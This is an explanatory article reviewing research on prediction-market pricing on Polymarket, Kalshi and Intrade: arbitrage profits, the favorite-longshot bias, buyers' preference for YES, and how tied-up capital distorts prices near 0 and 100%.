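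Gebele and colleagues estimate that traders earned $1.086 million through conversion and $32,283 by buying complete sets to hold until settlement. Conversion thus produced 97% of the profit, even though that side showed only 36 violations. Traders who can convert probably take such profits almost as soon as they appear, so an observer of the order books seldom sees the opportunities.

Conversion has become more competitive. The median profit per conversion was about $1 until July 2024, about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and 8 cents by early 2026. Ten addresses made roughly three quarters of the total profit. Only $205,531 of the total came from converting complete NO sets directly into cash. The rest came mainly from partial conversions, where the trader also has to sell or value the YES shares received, so the total is partly an estimate. It also excludes 75 conversions by three addresses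 on December 12, 2025, which appeared to earn $381,748 in seven minutes. Gebele and colleagues suspect these were transfers between related accounts.

### $40 million or $291,424?

Saguillo and colleagues give a much larger figure for Polymarket arbitrage, estimating that traders extracted about $40 million between April 2024 and April 2025.

| Strategy | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| YES and NO on the same contract | $10.58 million |
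| Buying YES across a one-winner event | $11.09 million |
| Buying NO across a one-winner event | $17.31 million |
| Selling YES or NO across a one-winner event | $0.62 million |
| Combining two logically linked events | $0.10 million |

Gebele and colleagues applied their own method to the same twelve months and found $291,424, about a hundredth of the $29 million from one-winner events alone.

The methods differ mainly in what counts as a single trade. Saguillo and colleagues grouped everything an address bought within 950 blocks of the Polygon blockchain. They describe this as about an hour, though at Polygon's usual two seconds a block it is closer to half an hour. Suppose a trader buys YES on A at 40 cents, good news lifts A to 60 cents, and twenty minutes later the trader buys YES on B, the only other answer, at 40 cents. Both positions together cost 80 cents, so the method records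 an arbitrage profit of 20 cents. But the two were never available together for 80 cents. The profit came from the rise in A's price, which the trader locked in by buying B.

Saguillo and colleagues also allowed a trader to skip unlikely answers, and added an estimate of what the missing shares would have cost. The estimate could use a contract's last price from up to 5,000 blocks earlier, or nearly three hours. A trader who skips unlikely answers isn't guaranteed a profit, because one of them may win, though skipping them is a sensible way to trade.

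The $10.58 million from single contracts is doubtful for another reason. On Polymarket the YES and NO sides share one set of orders, so the quotes should never let a trader buy both at once for less than $1. Gebele and colleagues checked this against 308 million messages from the exchange over seven days in May 2026 and found 20 isolated mismatches, which they attribute to the data feed. They left single-contract arbitrage out of their analysis. Traders may well have bought both sides for less than $1, but they would usually have had to buy them at different times.

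The stricter method requires proof of how the trader carried out the arbitrage. A conversion counts only if the trader acquired the NO shares within the previous five blocks, about ten seconds, and a set held for settlement counts only if the trader completed it within ten minutes. This surely misses some real arbitrage, such as sets that a trader assembled over an afternoon. In *Arbitrage in Prediction Markets Strategies, Impact and Open Questions*, a forum post about the study, Saguillo and colleagues call their own figures an upper bound because they assume that traders held every position to the end.

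The true amount probably lies between the two estimates. The lower one is better evidence of whether the displayed prices contradicted each other, because it comes closer to counting profits that were available at a single moment. The $40 million figure includes a good deal of ordinary trading while prices were moving, so it is poor evidence that Polymarket's prices were badly incoherent.

### From basketball to thin AI markets

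Some of Polymarket's busiest contracts concern basketball. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) uses 75 million snapshots of the order books for 173 games in February and March 2026, when these contracts carried no trading fees. Across 3,042 contracts, it reports only 7 episodes during play in which the two sides of one contract together cost less than $1. The median episode lasted 3.6 seconds. Some of the seven may not have been real, because Gebele and colleagues found mismatches in the exchange's data feed.

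Cheng and colleagues also compared logically linked contracts with separate order books, which are closer to the contracts on an AI event. A team that wins by at least two points has also won the game, so YES on winning by two or more should never cost more than YES on winning. They found 290 episodes in which traders could have profited because prices broke this rule. All but 11 occurred during play, mostly in the final minutes, when each basket changes the odds sharply. The median episode lasted 16 seconds and offered a return of about 1%. In 77% of the episodes there weren't enough shares on offer to spend $100, and the average quantity available was 14.8 shares, which would yield a profit of about 15 cents at a 1% return.

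The study's snapshots were several seconds apart, so it missed any error that appeared and disappeared between them. It also didn't cover events with many possible outcomes. Still, it suggests that where many traders watch closely related contracts, they remove most contradictions within seconds and leave only small ones.

We shouldn't expect the same of a thinly traded AI event, which is better compared with the period after a basketball game has ended but before Polymarket settles it. Market makers then withdraw their offers, and the median spread rises from 10% of the price during play to 75%. This period accounts for 30 of the 37 apparent errors within single contracts and 233 of the 523 between linked contracts. Cheng and colleagues discarded all of these as leftovers from abandoned order books. The thinly traded event on the second-ranked AI model may have been in a similar state while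 its result was still open.

Prices in events with several answers also seem to add up better when traders pay close attention. Zang and colleagues single out Polymarket's recurring four-answer events on US interest-rate decisions, where a complete YES set typically costs only 1 to 3 cents more than $1. In the Anthropic valuation event, a complete set cost 14 cents more than $1. That event has eight answers, but they estimate that doubling the number of answers adds only about 4 cents. Most of the difference must therefore have other causes, and thinner trading is the obvious candidate.

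Wide spreads can make large pricing errors unprofitable to correct. If the spreads in the Anthropic event stayed the same, its midpoints could total anything from about 84 to 116 cents without giving arbitrageurs a profitable trade after current fees. The actual total was 100.9 cents, but arbitrage did not require it to be that close to 100. The absence of profitable arbitrage means that prices must be close to coherent in a heavily traded event with narrow spreads, but in a thin AI event it may mean only that correcting the prices would cost more than it earned.

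## Why are unlikely answers priced too high?

Even when arbitrage keeps the prices of an event's outcomes summing to 100%, the favorite-longshot bias can leave unlikely outcomes overpriced and the favorite underpriced. In betting data going back to the 1940s, this pattern is far more common than its opposite.

Researchers measure the bias either by comparing prices with how often shares pay out (calibration) or by calculating buyers' returns. Suppose shares at 5 cents pay out 3% of the time. The price is 2 points too high as a forecast, and buyers lose 40% on average because each 5 cents buys a payout worth an average of 3 cents. The opposite side of the same contract costs 95 cents and pays out 97% of the time. Its price is 2 points too low, but its buyers gain only about 2% on average. A study of returns can therefore report a large loss where a study of calibration reports an error of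 a point or two. In both kinds of study, a "favorite" is usually any share with a high price, including a NO share on a company that has little chance of winning.

Richard Griffith described the bias in American horse races in 1949. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, confirmed it with data on all 6.4 million horse starts in the US from 1992 to 2001. Bets on horses at odds of 100/1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, bets on horses picked at random lost 23%, and bets on the favorite in every race lost 5.5%. Even bets on favorites lost money because the track keeps a share of all bets. The pattern was just as clear in Australia and Britain, though earlier studies had not found it in some races in Hong Kong and Japan.

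### Bad estimates or a taste for long odds?

Bettors might overpay for long shots because they misjudge small chances. In laboratory studies, people have trouble telling small probabilities from tiny ones and price both similarly. Or bettors might judge the chances correctly but like the prospect of a big win enough to accept a worse return.

Take a horse at 100/1, where a winning $1 bet returns $101, and suppose such bets lose 61% on average. The horse must then win about 0.39% of the time. If bettors care only about expected winnings, they must think its chance is about 1%, the chance at which the bet breaks even. If they know the true chance, the $101 must be worth about 259 times as much to them as the dollar they stake. Either assumption fits this price exactly, and either can fit the prices at all other odds with a suitable curve for how bettors judge chances or value money, so data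 on simple bets can't be used to tell which is right.

Snowberg and Wolfers used more complicated bets to test whether the bias comes from misjudged chances or a taste for risk. One such bet is the exacta, which is a bet on which horse will come first and which second. Simple bets at 4/1 and at 9/1 had about the same return, a loss of 18%. If misjudged chances cause the bias, bettors must judge chances equally well across that range, so an exacta on two such horses should return about the same in either order. If a taste for risk causes it, bettors should accept a lower return on the riskier order, with the 9/1 horse first. The prices of exactas and similar bets fitted the misjudgment explanation better.

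Long shots can also cost too much when traders are right on average but disagree. If a company has a 2% chance, some traders will estimate almost zero and others 6%, and the second group will buy the YES shares. On average, they will lose money to the sellers. Takers among them will lose more, because they pay the ask and often a fee. One extra cent is a fifth of the price of a 5-cent share but only about 1% of the price of a 95-cent share. If disagreement and trading costs were the only causes, takers should lose on cheap shares and makers should profit.

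### Makers lose on long shots too

Kalshi's trade records allow a direct test, because they show which side of each trade was the taker. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 contracts from the exchange's launch in 2021 to April 2025. They left out contracts that had less than $1,000 of trading, had a final spread above 20 cents or lasted less than 24 hours. For each contract studied, they recorded the last trade before closing and, where available, earlier trades at 24-hour intervals up to ten days before. This gave them 313,972 prices, counting the YES and NO sides of each trade separately.

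Buyers of shares that cost 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money, including fees. The losses shrank as prices rose, and buyers of shares above 50 cents made small gains. Across all prices, makers lost 9.64% on the average contract and takers lost 31.46%.

Before fees, one trader's loss is another's gain. Both sides still had negative average returns because these averages give each percentage return the same weight, however much money was at stake. When a 5-cent share loses, its buyer loses 100%, while the buyer of the 95-cent share on the other side gains only 5.3%.

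Makers who bought at 10 cents or less also lost money, though less than takers did. Disagreement among traders can't explain that alone. When Bürgi and colleagues modeled the exchange with traders who disagreed but were right on average, makers earned their highest returns on cheap shares, the reverse of what happened. The model fit the data only when traders' average belief was slightly too close to 50%. In the best-fitting versions, it was 6% to 12% of the way from the true probability to 50%. At 9% of the way, traders would on average put a true 5% chance at about 9%.

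The model suggests that disagreement alone doesn't explain the high prices, but it can't rule out a taste for risk. It assumes that traders care only about expected profit, so in the model they overpay on average only if they misjudge the probabilities. Traders who like long odds could produce similar prices, as bettors could at the racetrack.

The bias was clear even in the fifth of contracts with the most trading volume. It is also hard to profit from. Makers who bought shares at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, but with a standard deviation of 33%, and most Kalshi contracts are too small to interest professional investors.

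### Buyers prefer YES

Kalshi's customers also overpay for YES shares that aren't long shots. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, April 2026, revised July 2026) examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades from July 2021 to March 2026. About 3 million were in "single-name" contracts, which concern one person or company, such as whether a chief executive will leave or a company will go public. The rest were in contracts on things like inflation, Bitcoin and the S&P 500.

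Weighted by shares traded, takers in single-name contracts bought YES 60.9% of the time, but the contracts settled YES only 32.5% of the time. Whether YES was too expensive also depends on the price paid, since a buyer who wins 32.5% of the time still makes money at an average price of 25 cents. Bartlett and O'Hara therefore compared each contract's average YES price with its result. They used only the first 80% of each contract's trading life, because late prices are close to the final answer and would hide the error. Across 6,386 single-name contracts, the average YES price was 4.5 points above the rate at which they settled YES. In the other group, the gap was 0.2 points.

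The single-name gap appeared in every price band and was widest in the middle. Contracts priced in the forties settled YES 37% of the time, 8.6 points less often than their prices implied. *Study's Finding* (Edelstein, 2026) gives a larger gap from the April version, in which contracts priced at about 46% settled YES only 21% of the time. The July figure of 37% is better because it weights contracts equally and so doesn't depend on a few very large ones.

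For a long shot, this preference for YES and the favorite-longshot bias both raise the YES price. For a favorite, the preference for YES still raises the price, but the favorite-longshot bias lowers it. Contracts on whether a particular AI company will go public belong to the single-name group, so their high-priced YES shares may not be the bargain that racetrack data would suggest.

Selling YES on every single-name contract would have earned $9.91 million before fees, more than twice what makers earned by trading both sides. But the profits varied more than three times as much from contract to contract, and all the contracts in the worst-performing fifth settled YES. Some YES buyers are well informed, and a trader who only sells YES has nothing to offset the losses to them. That helps explain why the overpricing has lasted. It even seems to have grown, since single-name takers lost increasingly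 often from late 2024 to early 2026. Bürgi and colleagues found some sign of a weaker favorite-longshot bias in early 2025, but their data cover all subjects and stop in April of that year.

### The bias varies by subject and date

The favorite-longshot bias is much stronger in political prices than in most others, and stronger in contracts with a long time to run than in those about to close. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) measured this with calibration slopes, estimated for Kalshi from 58.7 million trades up to the end of 2025. If there is no general tilt toward YES or NO, the true odds are the market's odds raised to the power of the slope. For example, a price of 20 cents means odds of 1 to 4, which a slope of 1.5 turns into 1 to 8. The 20-cent contract then has an 11% chance, and an 80-cent contract has an 89% chance. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, as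 in the favorite-longshot bias, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.

| Subject | Under 1 hour to closing | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
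| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Politics also had a high average slope on Polymarket, at 1.45. Short-term weather contracts had the opposite bias, with long shots too cheap, which Le attributes to traders overreacting to forecasts. More than a month before closing, five of the six subjects had slopes well above 1. Some of that may be a settlement discount, since traders pay less for a near-certain share if their money will be tied up for months.

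The individual slopes are not precise to two decimal places. When Le also divides trades by size, he estimates that about half the variation among the slopes is statistical noise. None of the six subjects is AI or technology. He also left out trades below 5 cents or above 95 cents, which would exclude half the contracts in the Anthropic valuation event.

### How a 19% loss becomes a 4% gain

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, did include the cheapest shares. They used 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. For each purchase in a settled contract, they calculated the return from holding the share until settlement, ignoring fees. Traders spent $273.6 million on shares priced below 10 cents, and whether those purchases lost money depends on how one averages the returns.

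| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents | 95% confidence interval | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.35% | −46.99% to +8.30% | +0.83% |
| Each contract | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% | +0.28% |
| Each event | +4.09% | +1.29% to +6.90% | +0.39% |

The sign of the average return can depend on whether we average over contracts or events. In a hypothetical example, one event has a single contract, on which buyers of cheap shares gained 20%. Another has nine contracts, and buyers lost 10% on each. The average over the ten contracts is a 7% loss, because nine of them belong to the second event. The average over the two events is a 5% gain.

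Polymarket's figures change sign for the same reason. The average return was −6.30% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted every contract equally, but +4.03% when they weighted every event equally and the contracts within each event equally. Weighting the contracts within each event by spending instead added only 0.06 percentage points. Almost all the reversal therefore comes from events with many contracts, which tended to have worse returns and count for more in the contract average. The dollar average is even lower than the contract average because traders spent most heavily on long shots in events where they did badly.

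Returns don't fall steadily as events get larger, however.

| Contracts in the event | Events | Return, contracts equal | Return, events equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198,231 | −2.34% | −2.34% |
| 2–5 | 23,247 | +39.51% | +47.26% |
| 6–10 | 15,020 | −16.05% | +8.93% |
| 11–25 | 8,106 | −15.40% | +32.32% |
| 26 or more | 1,836 | −34.16% | −11.64% |

The events with two to five contracts account for all of the 4.09% gain. The other events lost about 0.4% on average. Many of the events with two to five contracts were probably sports events, which had a median of three contracts. Sports was also the only one of seven categories, including Tech, in which cheap shares made money when each contract counted equally.

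A fifteen-company AI event would be in the 11–25 group, where the two averages have opposite signs and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe give no confidence intervals. The contract average, a loss of 15.40%, is more relevant to someone judging a single outsider in such an event. But it is unreliable because returns on very cheap shares depend on a few winners. One winning share bought at 1 cent returns 9,900%, enough to offset the total loss on 99 others when returns are averaged.

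The evidence is firmer for shares that cost slightly more. Shares priced between 2 and 10 cents had a dollar-weighted loss of 23.75%, with an interval from 12.81% to 34.69% that no longer includes zero. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted every share below 20 cents as a long shot, all three averages were negative, including the one that weights events equally.

Even the large losses reflect small errors in probability. Buyers of shares below 10 cents paid an average of 1.17 cents, and about 0.94% of those shares paid out, so the price was less than a quarter of a percentage point too high. The errors were much larger in the middle of the range, with each contract weighted equally. Shares at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.86 points less often than their prices implied, and shares at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.28 points more often. This pattern fits poorly with the theory that people mainly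 misjudge very small and very large chances.

The Polymarket data also cast doubt on some of the other explanations. Makers lost 17.56% of the money they spent on cheap shares, and takers lost 22.17%. Inexperience can't be the main cause, because the most experienced fifth of accounts still lost 21.55%. The losses also don't fall mainly on habitual gamblers. The tenth of accounts with the strongest past preference for long shots made 26.6% of the next month's purchases, but they lost 21.96%, about the same as the 20.33% lost by everyone else. This is evidence against the idea that a distinct group of risk-lovers keeps long shots expensive, but most traders could still share a milder taste for long odds, which is the explanation Snowberg and Wolfers tested at the racetrack.

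Long shots might also stay overpriced because selling them ties up too much cash. In events where Polymarket allows conversion, a seller can create a YES share on each of three answers with $1 instead of $3. If a shortage of cash were keeping sellers away, buyers of long shots should lose less in those events. They lost 25.76% of the money they spent in those events and 9.79% elsewhere. With contracts weighted equally, the losses were 7.80% and 5.94%. The two groups contain different events and both dollar-weighted intervals include zero, so the comparison doesn't show that sharing collateral makes the bias worse. But it also doesn't support the idea that reducing the cash needed to sell would remove the bias.

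### How one cent becomes twelve points

Suppose a favorite has a 76% chance of winning and twelve outsiders have 2% each. Fair prices would total 100 cents. If every outsider costs 3 cents and the favorite still costs 76, the total is 12 × 3 + 76 = 112 cents. An error of one cent per outsider, easy to miss on a single contract, adds 12 cents to the total.

Whether the favorite can stay at 76 cents depends on whether 3 cents is the bid for each outsider. If it is, NO on each outsider costs 97 cents, so a trader can buy all twelve NO shares for $11.64. The trader can convert these into $11 in cash and a YES share on the favorite, so that share costs a net 64 cents. Selling it for 76 cents earns 12 cents, less about 2.7 cents in fees. Traders can repeat this until the outsiders' bids fall, the favorite's price falls, or both. If people keep buying the outsiders at 3 cents, the favorite's price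 drops to 64 cents, ignoring fees. The prices are then coherent, totaling 100 cents, but the favorite is 12 points too low.

If 3 cents is only the midpoint between a bid of 1 cent and an ask of 5, the NO shares cost 99 cents each. Getting the favorite by conversion would then cost 88 cents, so the trade makes no sense and the displayed total can stay at 112.

On Kalshi, the excess seems to have raised the total more than it lowered the favorite's price. For contracts in one-winner events, Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the gap between results and prices. By that line, a YES share at 5 cents was about 1.7 cents too expensive, and one at 90 cents was about 0.2 cents too expensive. If the excess had mainly lowered favorites' prices, their YES shares should have been too cheap. However, these were last traded prices, so some may have been out of date. On Polymarket, the average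 error on cheap shares was only 0.23 cents, which would add less than 3 points across twelve outsiders.

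## What does tying up money do to prices near 0 and 100%?

Suppose a trader is certain that an AI company won't win in a market that settles in a year, and YES on that company sells for 4 cents. The trader could buy NO for 96 cents and collect $1 at settlement, a return of 4.2%. But government bonds might pay as much, and a bond is easier to sell early than a NO share. The trader then has no reason to bet, and the YES price can stay at 4 cents even if everyone knows the company will lose.

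The discount factor, D, is today's value of $1 paid at settlement. For someone who could earn 4.2% a year elsewhere, $1 in a year is worth 96 cents now, so D is 0.96. A NO share that is sure to pay $1 is worth D, so buying it makes sense only if it costs less than D, which means YES costs more than 1 − D. An answer with no chance of winning can therefore trade as high as 1 − D, or 4 cents in this example, without giving anyone a reason to correct it. At the same rate of return, that limit falls to about 2 cents six months before settlement and a third of a cent one month before.

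Having to wait for a payout makes both YES and NO shares worth less today, but their prices can't both fall to match. Suppose a company has a 10% chance and $1 paid at settlement is worth D = $0.96 today. Its YES share is then worth 9.6 cents and its NO share 86.4 cents, a total of 96 cents. But traders can exchange a pair for $1 at any time, so at least one side must cost more than it is worth. At any YES price from 9.6 to 13.6 cents, a trader who knows the true chance can't expect to profit from buying either side, after allowing for the wait. For a true probability q, this band runs from qD to 1 − (1 − q)D, so it is always 1 − D wide. It runs from 0 to 4 cents for an answer with no chance and from 96 cents to $1 for a certain one.

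We can tell from the band which errors can last, but not where in the band the price will be. A hopeless answer trades at 4 cents only if somebody still wants to buy it at that price.

### How far the total can drift

The same reasoning gives the range of price sums that arbitrage won't correct. Suppose exactly one of n answers will win, traders can't use conversion, and there are no fees or spreads. If the YES prices total S dollars, buying the complete YES set makes sense only if S is less than D, today's value of the $1 it will pay.

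The complete NO set still costs n − S, but the n − 1 dollars it pays at settlement are worth only (n − 1)D today. Buying it makes sense only if

n − S < (n − 1)D, which is the same as S > 1 + (n − 1)(1 − D).

Arbitrageurs therefore have no reason to act while S is between D and 1 + (n − 1)(1 − D). With 11 answers and a D of 0.96, that range is 0.96 to 1.40. At the upper end, a certain winner could trade at $1 and ten companies with no chance of winning at 4 cents each. The complete NO set would then cost $9.60 and pay $10 a year later, a 4.2% return that the trader could also earn elsewhere.

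Conversion removes most of this range. A trader who can turn the complete NO set into $10 immediately doesn't have to wait a year, so any total above $1 plus fees is worth correcting. The lower limit doesn't change, because conversion doesn't help someone who buys a complete YES set. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*, a company blog post, describes conversion as pulling the total back to $1 from either side, but conversion only corrects totals that are too high. This fits the order-book evidence that nearly all the remaining errors on Polymarket are complete YES sets selling for less than $1.

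Conversion also limits how much the wait for a payout can inflate the outsiders' prices. If one company is certain to win, its YES share is worth 96 cents today. Because conversion holds the total to $1, the YES prices of the ten companies with no chance can add up to only 4 cents, an average of 0.4 cents each. Without conversion, each of them could cost 4 cents. Even with prices that add up to $1, the favorite's price is still 4 points too low as a probability.

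### A 3% chance of the Second Coming

Polymarket's contract "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" almost isolates the effect of tying up money, because few of its traders can have had much doubt about the answer. Eric Neyman's blog post *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* (March 2025) reported a stable price of 3% three days after the contract opened. A NO share at 97 cents would have returned 3.1% in a little over nine months, or about 4% a year. One commenter noted that one-year Treasury bills paid about the same. Neyman calculated that a trader would have had to lock up more than $1 million to push the price down to 1%, and would have earned about $13,000.

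NO later traded at around 96 cents for months (Gebele and Matthes, *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, 2026). By the end of the year, people had wagered $3.3 million on the question. Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) gives the profit from NO as an annual rate, which is about the annualized return on a share bought at 96 cents with nine months to go.

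Having to wait for the payout explains why traders didn't push YES down to zero, but not why anyone paid 3 cents for it. Neyman preferred a theory from his friend Jesse Richardson, a Polymarket trader, that the buyers planned to resell. He doubted that they were believers, were joking, or expected Polymarket to settle the contract wrongly. Resellers could profit if, for example, a big election approached and traders who held NO wanted cash to bet on it. Those traders might sell NO for 94 cents instead of 97, which would lift YES from 3 cents to 6 and double the YES buyers' money. On this theory, buying YES is a bet that D will fall. If it doesn't, the YES price drifts down to zero as settlement approaches, and the buyers lose.

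This trade had worked before. In late October 2024, YES on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky, a safely Republican state, cost about 0.3 cents. On election day it reached about 1.5 cents, which Neyman attributes to NO holders who needed money for other bets. In June 2024, the market had given the Democrats a 6.5% chance in Kentucky, while Neyman thought the real chance was about 1%. Traders could have bought NO for a fairly safe return of 16% a year, but passed it up, presumably because they had better uses for the cash.

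The Kentucky prices show that D can move sharply, but not that buyers of the Jesus contract were counting on it. A commenter relayed the view of a well-known trader, Semiotic Rivalry, who said he knew the largest YES holders. He thought resale and Polymarket's rewards for makers were both part of the explanation. To earn those rewards on a contract below 10 cents, a maker must post offers on both sides, so some bids for YES may have come from people who didn't want to own it.

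The 2026 version of the contract rose because traders had begun betting on whether its price would pass 5%, which gave some of them a reason to push it up, according to Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket*. A price of a few cents can reflect the cost of tying up money, rewards for market makers or a side bet, even when nobody thinks the event will happen.

### Measuring the discount

Gebele and Matthes estimated D from thousands of Polymarket contracts. They model the price of a share as its expected payout multiplied by a discount factor:

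P = E[X] · D(τ).

Here X is the payout, $1 or nothing, so E[X] is the probability that the share pays. D depends on τ, the time left until settlement. Because the YES and NO prices must total $1, this equation can't hold for both sides of a contract. The estimates come from the expensive side, where the discount is easiest to see.

Polymarket had listed 323,342 contracts by the end of 2025, and 36,349 of them passed the main test of one side staying at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. Contracts also had to run for at least two weeks. Gebele and Matthes excluded any whose price later reversed sharply and left convertible events out of their main estimates.

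A price of 93 cents might reflect a long wait or real doubt about the answer. To separate the two, the estimate uses only the highest prices at each distance from settlement. Among contracts that settle in 200 days, for example, traders should have the least doubt about the most expensive ones, so most of the gap between their price and $1 should come from the wait. The very highest prices implied an average return of 3.06% a year. Two slightly less strict versions, which depend less on a few odd quotes, gave 4.36% and 6.89%.

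They then tested whether these discounts explain why near-certain shares look cheaper the further they are from settlement, using 154,298 daily prices of 90 cents or more from 4,273 contracts. For each extra day before settlement, the gap between the final payout and the price grew by 0.017 cents, or about 6.1 cents over a year. Dividing each price by the estimated D cut this growth by 48%, 60% or 88%, depending on which of the three estimates they used. When they estimated D from some events and applied it to others, the cuts ranged from 56% to 93%.

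The rate largely determines the size of each cut. Subtracting about 3 cents a year from a slope of 6.1 cents leaves about half of it, and subtracting more than 5 leaves very little. The test therefore shows that discounts estimated from the very highest prices are about large enough to explain the pattern in all the near-certain prices, but it can't show that waiting is the cause.

The correction hardly improves the forecasts overall. Gebele and Matthes measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a lower score is better. They also measured how well calibrated the prices were.

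| Time to settlement | Brier score before correction | Reduction in Brier score | Reduction in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 days | 0.032 | 0.16% | 1.15% |
| 30–60 days | 0.063 | 0.27% | 5.20% |
| 60–120 days | 0.085 | 0.34% | 11.99% |
| 120–180 days | 0.086 | 0.80% | 12.18% |
| Over 180 days | 0.107 | 0.61% | 20.02% |

Correcting for the discount barely changes the Brier score because most of the score comes from uncertainty that no correction can remove. If an event happens, a forecast of 96% scores 0.0016 and a forecast of 100% scores zero, a tiny difference compared with an average score of 0.107. The discount matters more to someone adding up fifteen prices or deciding whether an outcome priced at 3 cents has any chance at all.

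Gebele and Matthes also found that the highest prices stayed closer to $1 in convertible events than in other events at most distances from settlement, and that they were closer in events with six to eight answers than in events with three to five. The theory predicts this, since more answers share the same discount. But events with more answers also tend to have more hopeless ones, whose NO shares would be close to $1 anyway, so the shared discount may not explain all of the difference.

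Kalshi's highest prices were also closer to $1 than those of Polymarket's non-convertible contracts, and they fell less as the wait grew. Kalshi pays interest on open positions, which reduces the cost of waiting. But the exchanges also differ in their users, fees, subjects and settlement rules, and Gebele and Matthes don't treat the comparison as proof that interest caused the difference.

### Discount or doubt?

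If traders are certain that a share will pay in a year, a price of 96 cents implies a D of 0.96. If they think there is a 1% chance that it won't pay, D is 0.97 and the implied return falls from 4.2% to 3.1%. If they think the chance is 4%, there is no discount. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that their estimated returns are too high if traders have any doubt that the highest-priced shares will pay.

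They looked at individual contracts to see whether the outcome was likely to be in much doubt. One was on whether the Earth is flat, another on whether US inflation would pass a threshold far above its actual level, and a third on whether the US government would default by 2027, a risk that can be estimated separately from the price of default insurance. Even in such cases, a trader might worry that the contract would be settled wrongly. Commenters on Neyman's post mentioned a Polymarket contract on a US–Ukraine minerals deal that settled YES although, they said, no deal had happened.

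Contracts whose result is already public can trade for hours or days before settlement, but their prices are weak evidence of the return traders would want for a six-month wait. Buyers offer 99.9 cents for the winning shares, and some holders accept to get their cash at once. Polymarket's smallest price step is a tenth of a cent, so 99.9 cents is the highest price that leaves a buyer any profit. If settlement comes an hour later, that tenth of a cent is a simple annual return of nearly 900%.

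Excluding contracts that later reversed is a bigger problem, because it uses information traders didn't have. Suppose 100 contracts trade at 96 cents and 4 of them collapse, so the price was exactly right. If we drop those 4, the other 96 all pay $1, and 96 cents looks 4 cents too low. Contracts with longer to run have more time to collapse, so the exclusion could produce some of the pattern that Gebele and Matthes attribute to waiting. Estimating D on one group of events and testing it on another doesn't fix this, since reversals are excluded from both groups.

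### Earlier evidence from Intrade

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found a similar pattern without that exclusion. They used 512,612 trades in 1,787 contracts on the now-closed exchange Intrade. Nearly all the contracts ran for a month or more. At a price of 20 cents, YES paid out 15.3% of the time, and at 80 cents, 87.4%. The bias was stronger more than 100 days before a contract's end than in the last 100 days.

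Page and Clemen also explain why waiting should push prices toward 50% instead of leaving them anywhere in the band. Suppose YES costs 80 cents and D is about 0.91, so that traders want a 10% return for the wait. A trader will buy YES only if they think its chance is above 88%, and NO only if they think it is below 78%. Traders whose estimates fall in between stay out. This range extends 8 points above the price but only 2 points below it, because buying YES ties up 80 cents and buying NO ties up only 20. If most traders' beliefs cluster around a high probability, the wait deters more buyers of YES than of NO, and the price falls. For a cheap contract, it deters more buyers of NO, and the price rises.

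However, the bias on Intrade was too large for ordinary interest rates to explain. The contracts ran for 205 days on average. If a contract has a true chance of 15.3%, interest at 4.2% a year over 205 days can raise its price to at most about 17.2 cents, well short of 20 cents. Political contracts were further off, paying out only 10.9% of the time at 20 cents, and there is no obvious reason why tying up money should cost more in politics.

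To check whether traders could have profited, Page and Clemen divided the contracts by starting date and tested a rule on the later half, buying everything above 50 cents and selling everything below it. The rule returned 9.55% on average. Waiting for the payout would have canceled that gain only if traders required a return of 25% a year on their money. Some may have, since a skilled trader can reinvest the same cash many times in a year, but 25% is far above the 3% to 7% that Gebele and Matthes found.

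The model also fails near 0 and 100%. If savings accounts pay 5%, nobody interested only in profit should pay more than 95 cents for a share with a year to run. People on Intrade did, and prices at the very ends of the scale looked well calibrated. Page and Clemen suggest that the remaining traders were gambling for fun or trying to influence the published odds. Their method may also have hidden some of the error, because each estimate uses prices up to 10 cents away, which would blur a discrepancy of 2 or 3 cents.

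A simulation avoids the problem of separating doubt about an event from a discount for the wait, because the experimenter sets the true probability. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) had language models trade with one another and gave them the same information whether settlement was four days or two years away. The longer wait added only 0.72 points of bias, but it cut the share of their wealth that the models put into the market from 74.9% to 16.9%. Language models may not share human traders' preference for long odds, so this is weak evidence about the size of the bias on a real exchange. But it suggests that a long wait can keep most of the money out of a market while hardly moving its prices.

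### Losses that waiting can't explain

If the cost of waiting were the main reason unlikely answers are overpriced, their buyers should lose less in convertible events, where traders can share collateral, and hardly anything just before settlement. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that losses were no smaller in convertible events. On contracts scheduled to close within a day of the purchase, buyers of shares below 10 cents still lost 10.86% of the money they spent. The loss was 13.14% with each contract weighted equally, but only 0.90% with each event weighted equally.

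At 4.2% a year, a one-day wait lets the price of a share that is sure to lose stay about a hundredth of a cent too high. That is roughly 1% of 1.17 cents, the average price of purchases below 10 cents. Settlement sometimes comes later than the scheduled close, but Gebele and Matthes found that most contracts settle on the same day. Most of a loss of 11% or 13% must therefore have some other cause.

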